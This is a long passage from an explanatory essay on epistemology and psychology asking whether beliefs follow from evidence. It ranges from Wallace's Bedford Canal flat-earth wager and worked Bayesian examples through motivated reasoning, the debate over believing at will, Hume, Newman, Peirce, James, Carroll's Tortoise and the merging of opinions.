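# Do beliefs follow from evidence? How people respond to evidence and proof

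## What it would mean for evidence to determine belief

Whether beliefs follow from evidence is an old question in epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge, and psychologists and economists have also studied it by experiment since the 1960s. On one view, the evidence a person has encountered determines what they believe, so enough evidence, or a proof, must bring people to agree. Opponents hold that beliefs also depend largely on trust, prior belief, motive and habit, and that a person can watch a demonstration and still not accept the result.

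Thomas Kelly, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on evidence, describes a common picture of evidence as a neutral arbiter between rival theories. On this picture, objective inquirers let evidence guide them, so their views should converge as they come to share more of it. Many people explain the consensus in the natural sciences this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, makes a stronger claim in *What is Evidence?*. He says that beliefs that depend on the facts through a chain of cause and effect should be "contagious among honest folk", provided these people also believe each other to be honest.

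### The Bedford Canal wager

In January 1870 John Hampden, a biblical literalist who believed that the earth is flat, offered to bet up to £500 that no one could show an intelligent referee a convex railway, river, canal or lake. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, recalled in his memoir *My Life* (1905) that he asked the geologist Charles Lyell whether to accept. Lyell told him to go ahead: "It may stop these foolish people to have it plainly shown them."

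The two men chose a straight six-mile stretch of the Old Bedford Canal in Norfolk. Wallace rested a telescope on one bridge, hung a sheet with a black band on the other, and set up a pole with a disc halfway between, all three at the same height above the water. If the water were flat, the disc would cover the band. If it curved with the earth, the disc would stand about five feet too high. Hampden, his referee William Carpenter (a printer who had written a flat-earth book) and the umpire, a magazine editor named Walsh, agreed beforehand on a diagram of the two outcomes. Hampden had already approved an earlier version of the plan by post, writing that "It cannot fail to be thoroughly convincing one way or the other," which Wallace later quoted back to him in *Letters to John Hampden*.

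The disc stood well above the band. Wallace's referee, a surgeon named Coulcher, sketched the view, and Carpenter signed the sketch as correct. Carpenter then said that it proved nothing, because the telescope was not level and had no cross-hair. So Wallace borrowed a surveyor's level, which has a cross-hair marking the true horizontal. Through it, the middle signal appeared below the cross-hair, and the far signal appeared about the same distance below the middle one. Carpenter jumped for joy and said the equal spacing showed that the three points were in a straight line.

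It shows the reverse. On flat water, marks at the height of the instrument would all lie on the cross-hair. On a curved surface, the drop grows with the square of the distance, so a mark twice as far away has dropped four times as much and looks twice as low. Carpenter saw this spacing. Hampden declined to look through either telescope and said he trusted Carpenter. Walsh awarded the stakes to Wallace. Hampden called the experiment worthless and spent the next fifteen years libelling Wallace, for which he went to prison more than once.

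Most of this account comes from Wallace, who won the wager, though *The Field*, Walsh's magazine, printed the referees' sketches at the time. Scientific American's *Wallace's Woeful Wager* reproduces a passage in which Wallace concluded that such people "can never be convinced". One wager doesn't support that conclusion, because too many explanations fit it. Hampden hadn't looked through a lens himself and relied on the word of a man he trusted. He also had a lot at stake, since he wrote in 1885 that if the experiment was founded on fact, "then the whole of the Scriptures are false". Someone that sure of Scripture might reasonably want more evidence than an experiment on one canal. Carpenter did look, and drew what he saw accurately, but got the geometry wrong. Both men had money or reputation at stake. The record doesn't show how much trust, prior belief, misunderstanding and motive each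 contributed, and not everyone on Carpenter's side held out. In *Letters to the Editor Concerning the Bedford Canal "Flat Earth" Experiment*, Wallace noted that a Mr Westlake, whom Carpenter had quoted in his own support, had since admitted an oversight and deserted him.

### Three claims

Lyell's remark runs together three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false:

- The uniformity claim: the same evidence always yields the same belief.
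- The direction claim: evidence moves belief in the direction it supports, even if by too little or too much.
- The proof claim: a person who understands a proof accepts its conclusion.

The wager counts against the uniformity claim, because Coulcher and Carpenter saw the same views, vouched for each other's sketches and still came to opposite conclusions. It may also count against the direction claim, since Carpenter seems to have left the bridge more confident than he arrived, but nobody measured his confidence before and after. It does not count against the proof claim, because Carpenter did not understand the argument he was rejecting.

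The uniformity claim is different from determinism, the thesis that everything that happens, belief included, has causes sufficient to bring it about. A determinist can consistently reject the uniformity claim. In Yudkowsky's own example, light bouncing off a shoelace changes a photographic film and an eye but leaves a rock much as it was. Causes determine all three outcomes, which differ because the light strikes different things. A belief may likewise be fully caused and still have causes other than evidence.

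Upbringing is the obvious candidate. In his Gifford Lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined identical twins separated at birth, one raised a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. They meet at twenty and argue, but each has heard the other's arguments before and learned how to answer them. Each has reasons for her faith and has reflected on them. Yet Cohen argued that how their families raised them, not the quality of the data or of the reflection, typically explains the *difference* between their beliefs. He found the same pattern in a much less emotional subject. According to the blog post *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008), Cohen observed that philosophers trained at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction (between statements true by meaning alone and statements that depend on how the world is), while those trained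 at Harvard tended to reject it.

Cohen found it hard to see how people who notice this about themselves can rationally go on believing as before. Boot calls his argument fallacious in a reply also titled *Paradoxes of Conviction*. The causal point does not depend on which of them is right. But an Oxford training might change how a student responds to given arguments, or it might simply supply more of the arguments on one side. Only the first would count against the uniformity claim, because in the second case the two groups have different evidence. Cohen did not think the worry applied to every belief people are brought up with. Someone taught that the earth is round would probably have believed it was flat if his parents had taught him that, but Cohen thought he need not be troubled, since he can fairly say that his grounds are overwhelming.

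### Evidence, proof and credence

From here on, evidence means information that is more likely if a claim is true than if it is false, or the reverse. Kelly gives an equivalent definition, favoured by many philosophers of science, in which E is evidence for H if the probability of H given E is higher than the probability of H alone. The philosopher Peter Achinstein objected that news of the Olympic champion Mark Spitz going for a swim raises the probability that Spitz has just drowned, but is hardly evidence that he has. Defenders of the definition can answer that the news is evidence, but extremely weak evidence.

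A fact can also be evidence and still be useless to the person who has it. Koplik spots, small white spots inside the mouth, are a reliable sign of measles. A parent who has never heard of the connection can see the spots but would be unreasonable to conclude anything about measles from them. Carpenter was in a similar position with the surveyor's level.

In the strict sense, a proof is an argument whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. In everyday speech "proof" often means overwhelming evidence, as it did when Wallace wrote of proving the curvature of water. Even when someone has a strict proof, it may not always be reasonable for them to accept its conclusion. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evidence*, Kelly considers someone who correctly recognises a genuine mathematical proof. Expert mathematicians then tell her that it contains a flaw too subtle for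 her to detect. Arguably she should stop believing the conclusion, although the proof is sound.

Since belief comes in degrees, it helps to have a number for it. A credence is how confident a person is in a claim, from 0 to 100%. The prior is the credence before a piece of evidence is taken into account, and the posterior is the credence afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence: how many times more probable it is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, connects them:

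posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and a credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Changing one's credence in this way is called Bayesian updating. Underinference means changing it less than the rule requires, and overinference means changing it more.

### A worked example with two decks of cards

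*Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) quotes a problem that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set in 1972. In deck A, two-thirds of the cards are marked "a" and one-third are marked "b". In deck B, the proportions are reversed. Someone picks a deck at random and draws 12 cards from it, of which 8 are marked "a" and 4 are marked "b". How likely is it that the cards came from deck A?

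Each "a" card is twice as probable from deck A as from deck B, so it doubles the odds on deck A. Each "b" card halves them. Eight doublings and four halvings leave four doublings, and the likelihood ratio is 2⁴ = 16. Only the difference between the two counts matters: 4 "a" cards and no "b" cards would be exactly as strong, and so would 52 and 48. Because chance picked the deck, the prior odds are 1 to 1, the posterior odds are 16 to 1, and the correct answer is 16/17, or 94%. (The median answer in the experiment was 70%.)

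Now suppose that others watch the same draw with different priors, perhaps because they have heard that the dealer prefers deck B.

| Prior for deck A | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior for deck A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 16 to 99 | 14% |

All three observers have seen the same cards, made no mistakes and moved towards deck A by the same factor of 16, yet they still disagree. So the uniformity claim fails even for ideal reasoners, because their beliefs depend on both the evidence and the prior. The direction claim holds in every row. The observer in the last row has responded to the evidence exactly as she should and still thinks deck B is much more likely. Anyone who asked her only "which deck?" before and after the draw would record that the cards had not changed her belief.

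A defender of the uniformity claim can reply that a prior comes mostly from earlier evidence, so people with the same *total* evidence would agree. That claim is much weaker than Lyell's, since no two people have had the same evidence, and it doesn't explain where the first prior came from. More cards would also bring the observers closer to agreement. With 40 "a" cards and 20 "b" cards, the likelihood ratio passes one million, and even the observer who began at 1% ends above 99.9%.

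Everyone in the card example knows what is in the decks and saw the draw, so everyone agrees on the likelihood ratio. People may not agree on it when the evidence is a witness's report. Hampden, for example, came to regard Wallace as a liar and a swindler. If someone thinks that a witness would have reported a curve whatever the telescope showed, the report has a likelihood ratio of 1 for him, and under Bayes' rule he should ignore it.

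### Motivated reasoning

So far the reasoner has wanted only to get the answer right. Motivated reasoning is handling evidence in a way shaped by the conclusion one wants to reach. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), gives the standard account. It distinguishes the goal of being accurate from a "directional goal" of arriving at a particular conclusion. Kunda counted reasoning under either goal as motivated, but most later writers use the term only for the directional kind, and it has that meaning in the sections that follow.

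People who want to be accurate tend to put more effort into their judgments. In experiments by Philip Tetlock that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to have to justify their judgments of guilt in a simulated murder trial were less swayed by what they read first. This happened only if they were told before they saw the evidence, which suggests that the goal affected how they took the evidence in. But more care did not always produce better judgment. In another study, people who expected to justify themselves made their predictions less extreme in response to irrelevant details, and did so more than others did.

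Directional goals influence belief by affecting what people remember and which arguments they choose. Someone who wants to believe that she will do well at university may recall more of her past successes than her failures, and may build a theory about why her kind of personality succeeds. On Kunda's account, she cannot believe she will do well merely because she wants to. She needs a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if she cannot construct one, she will often have to accept the unwelcome conclusion. People reach the belief they want "only to the extent that reason permits". Because they do not notice that their search was one-sided, they keep what other psychologists had called an illusion of objectivity.

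Carpenter fits this description well. He objected that the telescope lacked a level and a cross-hair, and when he had both, he found a geometrical argument. But an honest man who was bad at geometry would have behaved in much the same way. Kunda acknowledged that critics had argued since the 1970s that people may draw a flattering conclusion because their prior beliefs make it plausible, not because they want it to be true. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, call this the observational equivalence problem. One climate sceptic dismisses a scientific report because it threatens his view, while another wants only the truth but has little trust in climate scientists. Both keep their original views, and we cannot tell them apart from their answers alone. The difference matters in practice because the second might listen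 to a source he finds credible.

Better experimental designs can partly separate the effects of belief and desire. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes an experiment in which Celniker and Ditto asked people whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it. The participants then judged the methods of a fictitious study of the policy, some of them without knowing its results. Belief and desire each contributed to bias in these judgments. But Hutmacher and colleagues point out that people may believe a policy works because they like it, or like it because they believe it works, so asking about each does not fully separate them.

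### What each kind of study can test

To test the uniformity claim, a researcher has to know that two people had the same evidence. To test the direction claim, the researcher has to measure belief before and after people see the evidence, or compare them with a randomly chosen group that did not see it. To test the proof claim, the researcher has to check understanding separately from agreement, because otherwise anyone who rejects a proof can be dismissed as not having understood it. The studies in the following sections meet these requirements to different degrees.

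| Kind of study | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical and formal argument | Whether ideal reasoners with the same evidence must agree | How actual people respond |
| Experiments with cards, balls or urns | The direction and size of a change in belief, against a correct answer | Whether people do the same when they care about the answer or doubt the source |
| Experiments with political evidence | Whether people on opposite sides move the same way | Whether trust, prior belief or motive explains a difference between them |
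| Experiments that correct false beliefs | Whether a correction weakens the belief or strengthens it | Whether the change lasts, unless researchers return later |
| Studies of logical and mathematical proof | Whether people who follow a proof accept it | How far the result carries over to claims that rest on observation |
| Observation outside the laboratory | Whether beliefs change when the stakes are real | What evidence each person met, and what they would have believed without it |
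| Surveys and clinical reports | How common a professed belief is, or how firmly a patient holds to it | Whether the answer reports a belief at all |

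## Philosophical arguments: evidence, will and the limits of proof

Philosophers have asked both how people form beliefs and how they ought to form them. Answering one question need not answer the other, because a duty to follow the evidence could exist even if nobody obeyed it. The most famous statement of such a duty is *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), in which the English mathematician W. K. Clifford told the story of a shipowner with an old and much-repaired ship.

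"The Ethics of Belief" by W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner who is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He doubts that it is seaworthy, but an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that the ship has survived many storms, trusts Providence to protect the families on board, and dismisses his suspicions of the builders as ungenerous. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance. Clifford held him guilty of the deaths, and thought he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford's general rule was that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". He applied it even to people who said they were too busy to study a question, arguing that such a person "should have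 no time to believe".

The story is a problem for the view that evidence determines what people actually believe. If evidence alone had fixed the owner's belief, he would have stayed worried. Clifford also thought that nobody who wishes to hold a belief can investigate it as fairly as someone in real doubt, so he agreed with his opponents that wishes can influence belief.

People who obeyed Clifford's rule could still disagree with each other. The rule does not specify how much evidence is sufficient, and Clifford's later remarks on this suggest a much more moderate standard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Belief*. It also doesn't oblige anyone to believe when the evidence *is* sufficient. Brand Blanshard added that obligation in his Gifford Lectures, where he reduced the ethics of the intellect to one principle: "Equate your assent to the evidence."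 This comes close to turning the uniformity claim into a duty, but it would produce agreement only among people who also weighed the evidence alike. A teaching text from Queensborough Community College objects that Clifford doesn't seem to have had sufficient evidence for his own rule.

### Why people cannot choose what to believe

Most philosophers deny that people can choose what to believe, though the shipowner seems to have chosen to believe in his ship. David Hume observed that people can imagine a man's head on a horse's body but cannot make themselves believe that such an animal ever existed. *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception* contrasts two explanations of this inability. Hume thought it was just a fact about human beings, like the inability to control hiccups, while Bernard Williams thought it followed from what a belief is.

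Williams's argument comes from his essay "Deciding to Believe" (1973), which Hieronymi (2009), in *Believing at Will*, quotes at length. In outline:

1. Someone who could acquire a belief at will could acquire it whether or not it was true.
2. To believe something is to take it to be true.
3. So she could not, in full consciousness, regard the result as a belief of hers and also know that she had acquired it at will.
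4. She could therefore never know of any belief that she had acquired it in this way.
5. But anyone who had the ability would have to know that she had it.

Jonathan Bennett accepted the conclusion but found a hole between the last two steps. He imagined a community, Credam, whose members occasionally will themselves to believe something and at once forget having done so. They manage it only where they already had some evidence for the belief and could sanely have come down on either side. Each Credamite knows that he sometimes does this, although he can never point to a present belief and remember willing it. A Harvard seminar handout, *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), makes a similar point about forgetting. People know that they can forget things, though nobody can know of a particular fact that she has forgotten it and still forgets it. (Forgetting is not an action, however, so the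 comparison may not hold.)

Hieronymi's own explanation is more convincing. She argues that the Credamites *make themselves* believe, which anyone can do by slower means. For example, someone who wants to believe that her office lights are on can flip the switch. Believing itself is not an action, because a person has to answer different questions about her beliefs than about her actions. Someone who believes that the butler did it must answer questions about the butler, while someone who raises her hand must answer questions about whether raising it was worthwhile. A bribe could be an excellent reason to raise a hand, but it has no bearing on the butler's guilt.

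William Alston, writing in 1988, relied on psychology instead. He asked readers to try to believe, immediately and for an imagined fortune, that the United States was still a British colony. As Timothy Perrine summarises the argument, Alston combined people's inability to believe at will with the principle that "ought" implies "can" to rule out any duty to believe one thing and not another. If Alston was right, Clifford's rule demands something that nobody can do. Clifford had already answered this in part by writing that even a man who cannot think otherwise still has a choice about how to act, and the shipowner could have had the hull inspected.

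Some researchers disagree. Turri, Rose and Buckwalter (2017), in *Choosing and refusing*, ran seven experiments on ordinary judgments about belief and found strong evidence that people's everyday concept allows for voluntary belief. This is much weaker evidence about the mind than about the concept, since people may be wrong about their own powers. *In search of doxastic involuntarism* argues that philosophers who call it impossible to form a belief intentionally have not explained how forming one differs from getting oneself to have one. Roeber, in *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will*, argues that nothing stops a person from believing at will when the evidence is evenly balanced. If that is correct, two people with the same balanced evidence could end up with different beliefs. The uniformity claim would then fail in such cases, but the direction claim would survive, because balanced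 evidence favors neither side.

Even if Williams and Alston were right that belief is never voluntary, this would rule out only choice as a cause of belief. It would not show that evidence determines what people believe, because a fear, a habit or a religious upbringing can produce a belief that a person never chose and that the evidence does not support.

### Is a state that cannot respond to evidence a belief?

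In *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, Helton (2020) makes the bolder argument that a state of mind must be responsive to evidence to count as a belief. Her first premise is that a person with strong, undefeated evidence against one of her beliefs has a rational obligation to revise it, though other obligations may outweigh this one. Her second is that nobody has such an obligation unless she is able to fulfil it. Helton concludes that anyone who has a belief must be able to revise it in response to such evidence, using the psychological equipment she already has. If she can't, her state of mind is something else, perhaps a pretence or an assumption.

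Alston used "ought implies can" to argue that there are no duties to believe. Helton uses it to argue that believers must be able to revise their beliefs. She can do so because she requires only that revision be something the person does, not that it be voluntary. People recognise a friend's voice and fall asleep, for example, without choosing to.

Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. She suggests that people need the concept of belief partly to pick out the attitudes that others can hope to change by offering evidence. Those attitudes require only a *capacity* to respond rationally. She rejects Helton's first premise because animals have beliefs but no duties to revise them. Bees update their mental maps when other bees dance to show where pollen is, so they have the capacity she requires. Caterpillars climb towards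 light to find food, and if someone puts a lamp at the foot of the tree, they climb down and starve, so whatever guides them is not a belief.

Both philosophers allow for stubborn believers, because something can block a capacity without destroying it. A glass wrapped in thick padding is still fragile. Distraction, social pressure or a strong desire to keep a belief may similarly block the capacity to respond to evidence, and Flores counts even clinical delusions as beliefs on these grounds. There is some evidence that such obstacles can be overcome. *The Revisability View of Belief*, an earlier draft of Helton's paper, describes a study by Schwind and colleagues in which people gave their opinion of drugs that improve mental or athletic performance and then chose one of eight arguments to read. They tended to pick an argument for their own side, and their views hardly changed. When the researchers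 encouraged them to read an argument for the other side, their views became more moderate.

Helton's draft discusses a possible counterexample to the theory. A woman learns, on excellent evidence, that her local farmers' market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to revise this one opinion. She sees notices that the market has moved to Sundays, and even wanders into it on a Sunday, but still turns up every Friday to shop. Most people would say that she believes the market is on Fridays. Helton argues that she does not, but a critic can keep the intuition that she does and conclude that some beliefs can't respond to evidence.

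Whichever side of that dispute is right, the theory does little to show how often people change their minds. If Hampden, who refused to look through Wallace's telescope, could have revised his opinion that the earth was flat, he had a belief and failed to revise it. If he could not, then according to the theory he did not believe that the earth was flat, although he went to prison over it. The theory does not predict in either case that a better experiment would have changed his mind. It supports a version of the direction claim with "can" in place of "does", and it does not support the uniformity claim.

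### The two-stage account

A theory of how evidence actually changes beliefs needs a mechanism. In *Updating, Evidence Evaluation, and Operators*, the psychologists Sommer, Musolino and Hemmer (2023) propose one with two levels.

On this account, evidence first has to pass through a level called evidence evaluation, which consists of five processes: searching for evidence, accepting or rejecting what turns up, specifying the hypotheses it might bear on, recalling relevant knowledge, and reasoning about it. Each process allows different methods. For example, a person can search for support or for counterexamples. Which method is readily available to her depends on her knowledge, habits of thought, goals, emotions and surroundings, so wishes can interfere with every process. Evidence that gets through then reaches the second level, updating, which is fast, unconscious, roughly Bayesian and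 unaffected by wishes.

In Lally (2023), *Study examines what drives belief*, Sommer gives the example of a person who has planned a picnic. However much she wants sunshine, she cannot keep believing it is dry when it is raining. But people can avoid unwelcome evidence, or work hard to explain it away. "By the time they're done, there is no reason to update," Sommer says, because they have already discredited the evidence.

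Clifford's shipowner fits the account well. He chooses not to order an inspection, which limits his search for evidence. He recalls the voyages the ship survived but not the repairs it needed, and he rejects the rumours about the builders. The remaining evidence does suggest a safe ship, so he forms a sincere belief by updating on it honestly. He never believes something just by wanting to. Kunda had said that people reach the conclusions they want only to the extent that they can justify them, and this account describes how they come to have that justification.

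The experimental support is still thin. Sommer (2024), in *Cognitive Processes and Judgmental Strategies in Belief Updating*, describes a test that he and Hemmer designed around an old puzzle. A coin flip picks one of two jars. In jar A, 70% of the marbles are orange and 30% are blue, and in jar B the proportions are reversed. Drawing eight orange marbles and four blue ones should raise the probability of jar A from 50% to about 97%. In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards found that people's estimates fell short of the correct answer, and fell further short when they saw all the marbles together than when they saw them one at a time. Sommer and Hemmer proposed that a judgment about a single marble comes straight from the updating level, while a batch needs deliberate evaluation. As they predicted, the single judgments were fast, hard for people to put into words, and often close to Bayes'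 rule, though their model also allowed for people who always answered 50% or never moved from their prior. Because nobody had a reason to hope for jar A, the experiment could not test whether wishes affect updating.

Other research suggests that they don't. *Hedonism as a motive for information search* found that people preferred sources biased towards good news, as the two-stage account predicts. But it attributed part of the resulting change in belief to asymmetrical updating, in which people believed positive predictions more readily than negative ones. Sommer and colleagues could answer that "believing more readily" happens at the acceptance stage. That may be right, but if every effect of desire counts as evidence evaluation by definition, no result could show that desire affects updating. The theory needs an independent way to tell evaluation from updating, so the marble experiment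 is worth extending to questions that people care about.

The account supports the uniformity claim only if "the same evidence" means the same input to the updating level, together with the same prior. Neither Lyell nor anyone else has used the phrase that way. Two people who read the same report will pass different versions of it to the updating level when one has picked it apart and the other has not. The account does support a limited form of the direction claim, in which evidence that a person has let through moves her belief the right way. Evidence that someone merely shows her may have no effect, or may even move her belief the wrong way, if she responds by recalling five arguments for her own side.

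### Belief without proof: Hume, Newman, Peirce and James

Clifford himself noticed that the most ordinary beliefs go beyond the evidence for them. A burnt child dreads the fire because it believes that today's fire will burn as yesterday's did, but the child has only experienced yesterday's. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume had asked what leads people to such beliefs. Bread has always nourished us, but no strict proof shows that the next loaf will, since we can suppose that it won't without contradiction. Arguing that the future will resemble the past because it always has would assume what is in question. Hume concluded that people form these beliefs by custom, or habit. After meeting two things together often enough, they see one and expect the other.

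Hume's argument is about how people actually form beliefs, and it shows that our beliefs about the world cannot all rest on proof. Bayes' rule does not supply the missing proof. Someone whose prior treated each day's fire as unconnected with every other day's would learn nothing about future fires from a burn, even if she applied the rule correctly. So the uniformity claim fails again unless people share a prior. The direction claim is safer, because a habit that grows with each repetition will usually follow the evidence, and Hume wrote approvingly that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". But hearing a thing said repeatedly can also form a habit. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume guessed that more than half of the opinions that prevail among mankind come from education, meaning ideas heard since infancy. Cohen's twins, raised Presbyterian and Catholic, fit this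 account.

John Henry Newman, an Anglican priest who became a Catholic and later a cardinal, argued in *An Essay in Aid of a Grammar of Assent* (1870) that belief does not closely follow argument. He was arguing against John Locke, who had held that people should proportion their degree of belief to the strength of their evidence. In Newman's view, an inference is conditional on its premises, whereas assent is unconditional, and people either give it or withhold it. He noted that people go on assenting after they have forgotten their reasons, sometimes stop assenting though the reasons are as good as ever, and may admit that an argument is good without accepting its conclusion. He wrote that every English reader is certain that Great Britain is an island, yet few could produce an argument to match that certainty. They have not sailed round it, but they have seen it on maps, learned it at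 school and never heard anyone deny it.

Newman's example of Britain being an island is weaker than it looks, because many small pieces of evidence can add up to near-certainty even if nobody can list them. Ten independent pieces, each only four times more likely if Britain is an island than if it isn't, have a combined likelihood ratio of more than a million. Newman came close to this point when he described how probabilities too slight to count separately can accumulate, and he called the ability to judge them the "illative sense". So the example shows that assent is not proportioned to *formal* inference, but it doesn't show that assent ignores evidence.

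Forgotten reasons are a more serious problem. In *Toward A Cognitive Science Of Beliefs*, Sommer, Musolino and Hemmer explain why a mind with limited capacity would be likely to have them. If a conclusion depends on four premises that seldom come to mind together, it makes sense to store the conclusion. The person may then forget the premises. If one later proves false, she may keep believing the conclusion because she no longer remembers what it rested on. New evidence then fails to change a belief that it should change, even though no wish or motive is involved.

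Newman was more willing to accept that proof compels belief than his reputation suggests. He could not conceive of someone who had in front of her the reasons why the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles and yet did not assent. René Descartes had held two centuries earlier that people cannot help believing what they perceive clearly and distinctly. Newman's version was more moderate because he confined it to short demonstrations. In a long and intricate proof, every step may be indisputable, but a reader who struggles to keep them all in mind at once may be slower to assent. On this view, the claim that proof compels belief is true of proofs that a person can take in at a glance and doubtful for the rest, which experiments can test.

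The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published *The Fixation of Belief* in the same year as Clifford's essay. Peirce regarded doubt as an irritation and inquiry as the struggle to end it, and he described four methods of ending it. Under the method of tenacity, a person repeats what he already thinks and avoids whatever might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper, in case it changed his mind about free trade. Under the method of authority, an institution teaches one doctrine and punishes dissent. Under the *a priori* method, people adopt whatever seems agreeable to reason, and Peirce thought this made opinion rather like taste. The method of science is the only one in which people let the matter be settled by something their own thinking cannot affect.

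If Peirce was right that people settle their opinions in all four ways, evidence in the ordinary sense is one cause of belief among several. He gave no figures, so his essay cannot show how common each method is. He argued that the first three are unstable. The tenacious man keeps meeting people who think differently, and eventually comes to think their opinions may be as good as his. Their disagreement is itself evidence, so even he encounters some. Peirce also expected that everyone who followed the scientific method far enough would reach the same conclusion, but this allows for a great deal of disagreement in the meantime.

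William James replied to Clifford in *The Will to Believe* (1896). He agreed that nobody can will himself to believe that Abraham Lincoln is a myth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defended belief without sufficient evidence only when the evidence does not settle the question and the choice is live, momentous and forced. A choice is live if the person could actually believe either option, and forced if doing nothing amounts to choosing. James had religious faith chiefly in mind, and he thought that in such cases "our passional nature" not only may decide but must.

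A common example is a patient who has read that people with his cancer are more likely to survive if they firmly believe that they will. Believing looks prudent, although his evidence is poor. One reply is that what he read is itself evidence, but it doesn't justify firm belief. If 60% of firm believers survive and 30% of other patients do, then once the patient believes, his evidence supports a credence of only 60%. Clifford's better reply was that people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence does not yet justify belief, so having to choose what to do does not force them to choose what to believe. This works for the shipowner and for most practical decisions, but not for the patient, because his benefit comes from the belief itself.

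James's main argument is about what people may or should believe. If it is sound, two reasonable people with the same inconclusive evidence may differ. He also observed that people do in fact differ in which beliefs are "live" options for them, meaning ones they see as real possibilities. His example was belief in the Mahdi, the redeemer whom many Muslims expect. He thought an Arab might well see this belief as a possibility but his American audience would not, which in terms of credences means that the audience's prior was close to zero.

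### The Tortoise and the limits of proof

With a strict proof, none of this should matter. Anyone who accepts the premises has no consistent way to reject the conclusion, whatever her prior or her upbringing. Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford, showed in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) that something is still missing. His Tortoise considers a short argument from Euclid:

- A: Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
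- B: The two sides of this triangle are things that are equal to the same.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that Z follows from them, and he challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant a further proposition, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and has Achilles write it in a notebook, but he still does not accept Z. Achilles then asks him to grant D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants D too, and Achilles says that logic now forces him to accept Z. The Tortoise replies that he could accept A, B, C and D and still not see that Z follows, unless he also grants E. When the narrator passes by again some months later, they are still adding premises and the notebook is nearly full.

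Achilles goes wrong by treating the rule of inference as one more thing to believe. Each time he writes it down he adds a premise, but no number of premises amounts to drawing a conclusion from them. In the 1940s the philosopher Gilbert Ryle used the story to argue that knowing a rule of inference means being able to use it, not having an extra piece of information. Hume had traced our beliefs about fire and bread to habit. Carroll's story suggests that reasoning from a proof also depends on something a person does, and that no argument can supply it to someone who doesn't already do it.

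Defenders of the proof claim can reply that the Tortoise merely utters the words of C. They can argue that if he understood "if A and B are true, Z must be true", and accepted A and B, he would accept Z, because drawing such conclusions is a large part of understanding "if". This is a good reply, but if refusing the conclusion is enough to show misunderstanding, the proof claim is true by definition. A fair test needs some other sign of understanding, such as whether a person can explain each step, spot an error in a faulty version or use the same rule on a different problem. The Tortoise might pass the first two tests, but in Carroll's telling he never uses the rule on a different problem.

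Yudkowsky generalised the point in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008). A mind is a physical system, and an argument persuades it only by causing changes inside it. For any mind that accepts a given argument, one can describe another that works the same way up to the moment of acceptance and then does the opposite. So no argument would persuade every possible mind. Flores could answer that a system that cannot respond to reasons on some question has no *belief* about that question, and that an argument's failure to persuade it is no more interesting than a failure to persuade a rock. But this answer also protects the claim by narrowing the group it applies to. Yudkowsky was writing about possible minds, and he allowed that some arguments might persuade every human being with an intact brain. The proof claim requires nothing stronger than that, so refuting it would take an actual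 person who follows a proof and still rejects its conclusion.

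## Formal arguments: how the same evidence can leave reasonable people apart

Yudkowsky's stubborn minds are imaginary, and a real person who rejects a good argument may just be reasoning badly. But people who follow Bayes' rule without error can also disagree, as the observers of the card draw did, and the same evidence can even move their beliefs further apart. However, mathematicians have proved that such people must come to agree under certain conditions, so how often they can keep disagreeing depends on how often those conditions hold.

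### When opinions must converge

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published the best-known result of this kind in 1962. Suppose two people watch the same endless stream of observations and update by Bayes' rule. Their priors may be very different, but neither gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible. Blackwell and Dubins proved that each should then expect, with probability 1, that their predictions about the rest of the stream will become arbitrarily close to each other.

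QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* illustrates this with a coin. A sceptic thinks the next flip has an 11% chance of landing heads, and an optimist thinks 89%. Each holds that opinion about as firmly as if it came from nine earlier flips. After n new flips, whatever they show, the gap between the two predictions is 7/(n + 9). It starts at 78 percentage points and falls to about 6 after 100 flips and about 1 after 600. Agreement about the whole future takes longer. In a simulation, the largest gap between their probabilities for any claim about that future, such as one about the long-run share of heads, fell from 99 percentage points to only 23 after 600 flips.

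The condition about zero matters because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds, and zero times anything is zero. If Hampden gave a round earth no chance at all, no number of canal experiments could have changed his mind. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, argue that rationality does not require people to meet this condition. When there are infinitely many possibilities, such as every exact length of time a boxing match might last, a person has to give some of them zero probability, and two people may choose different ones.

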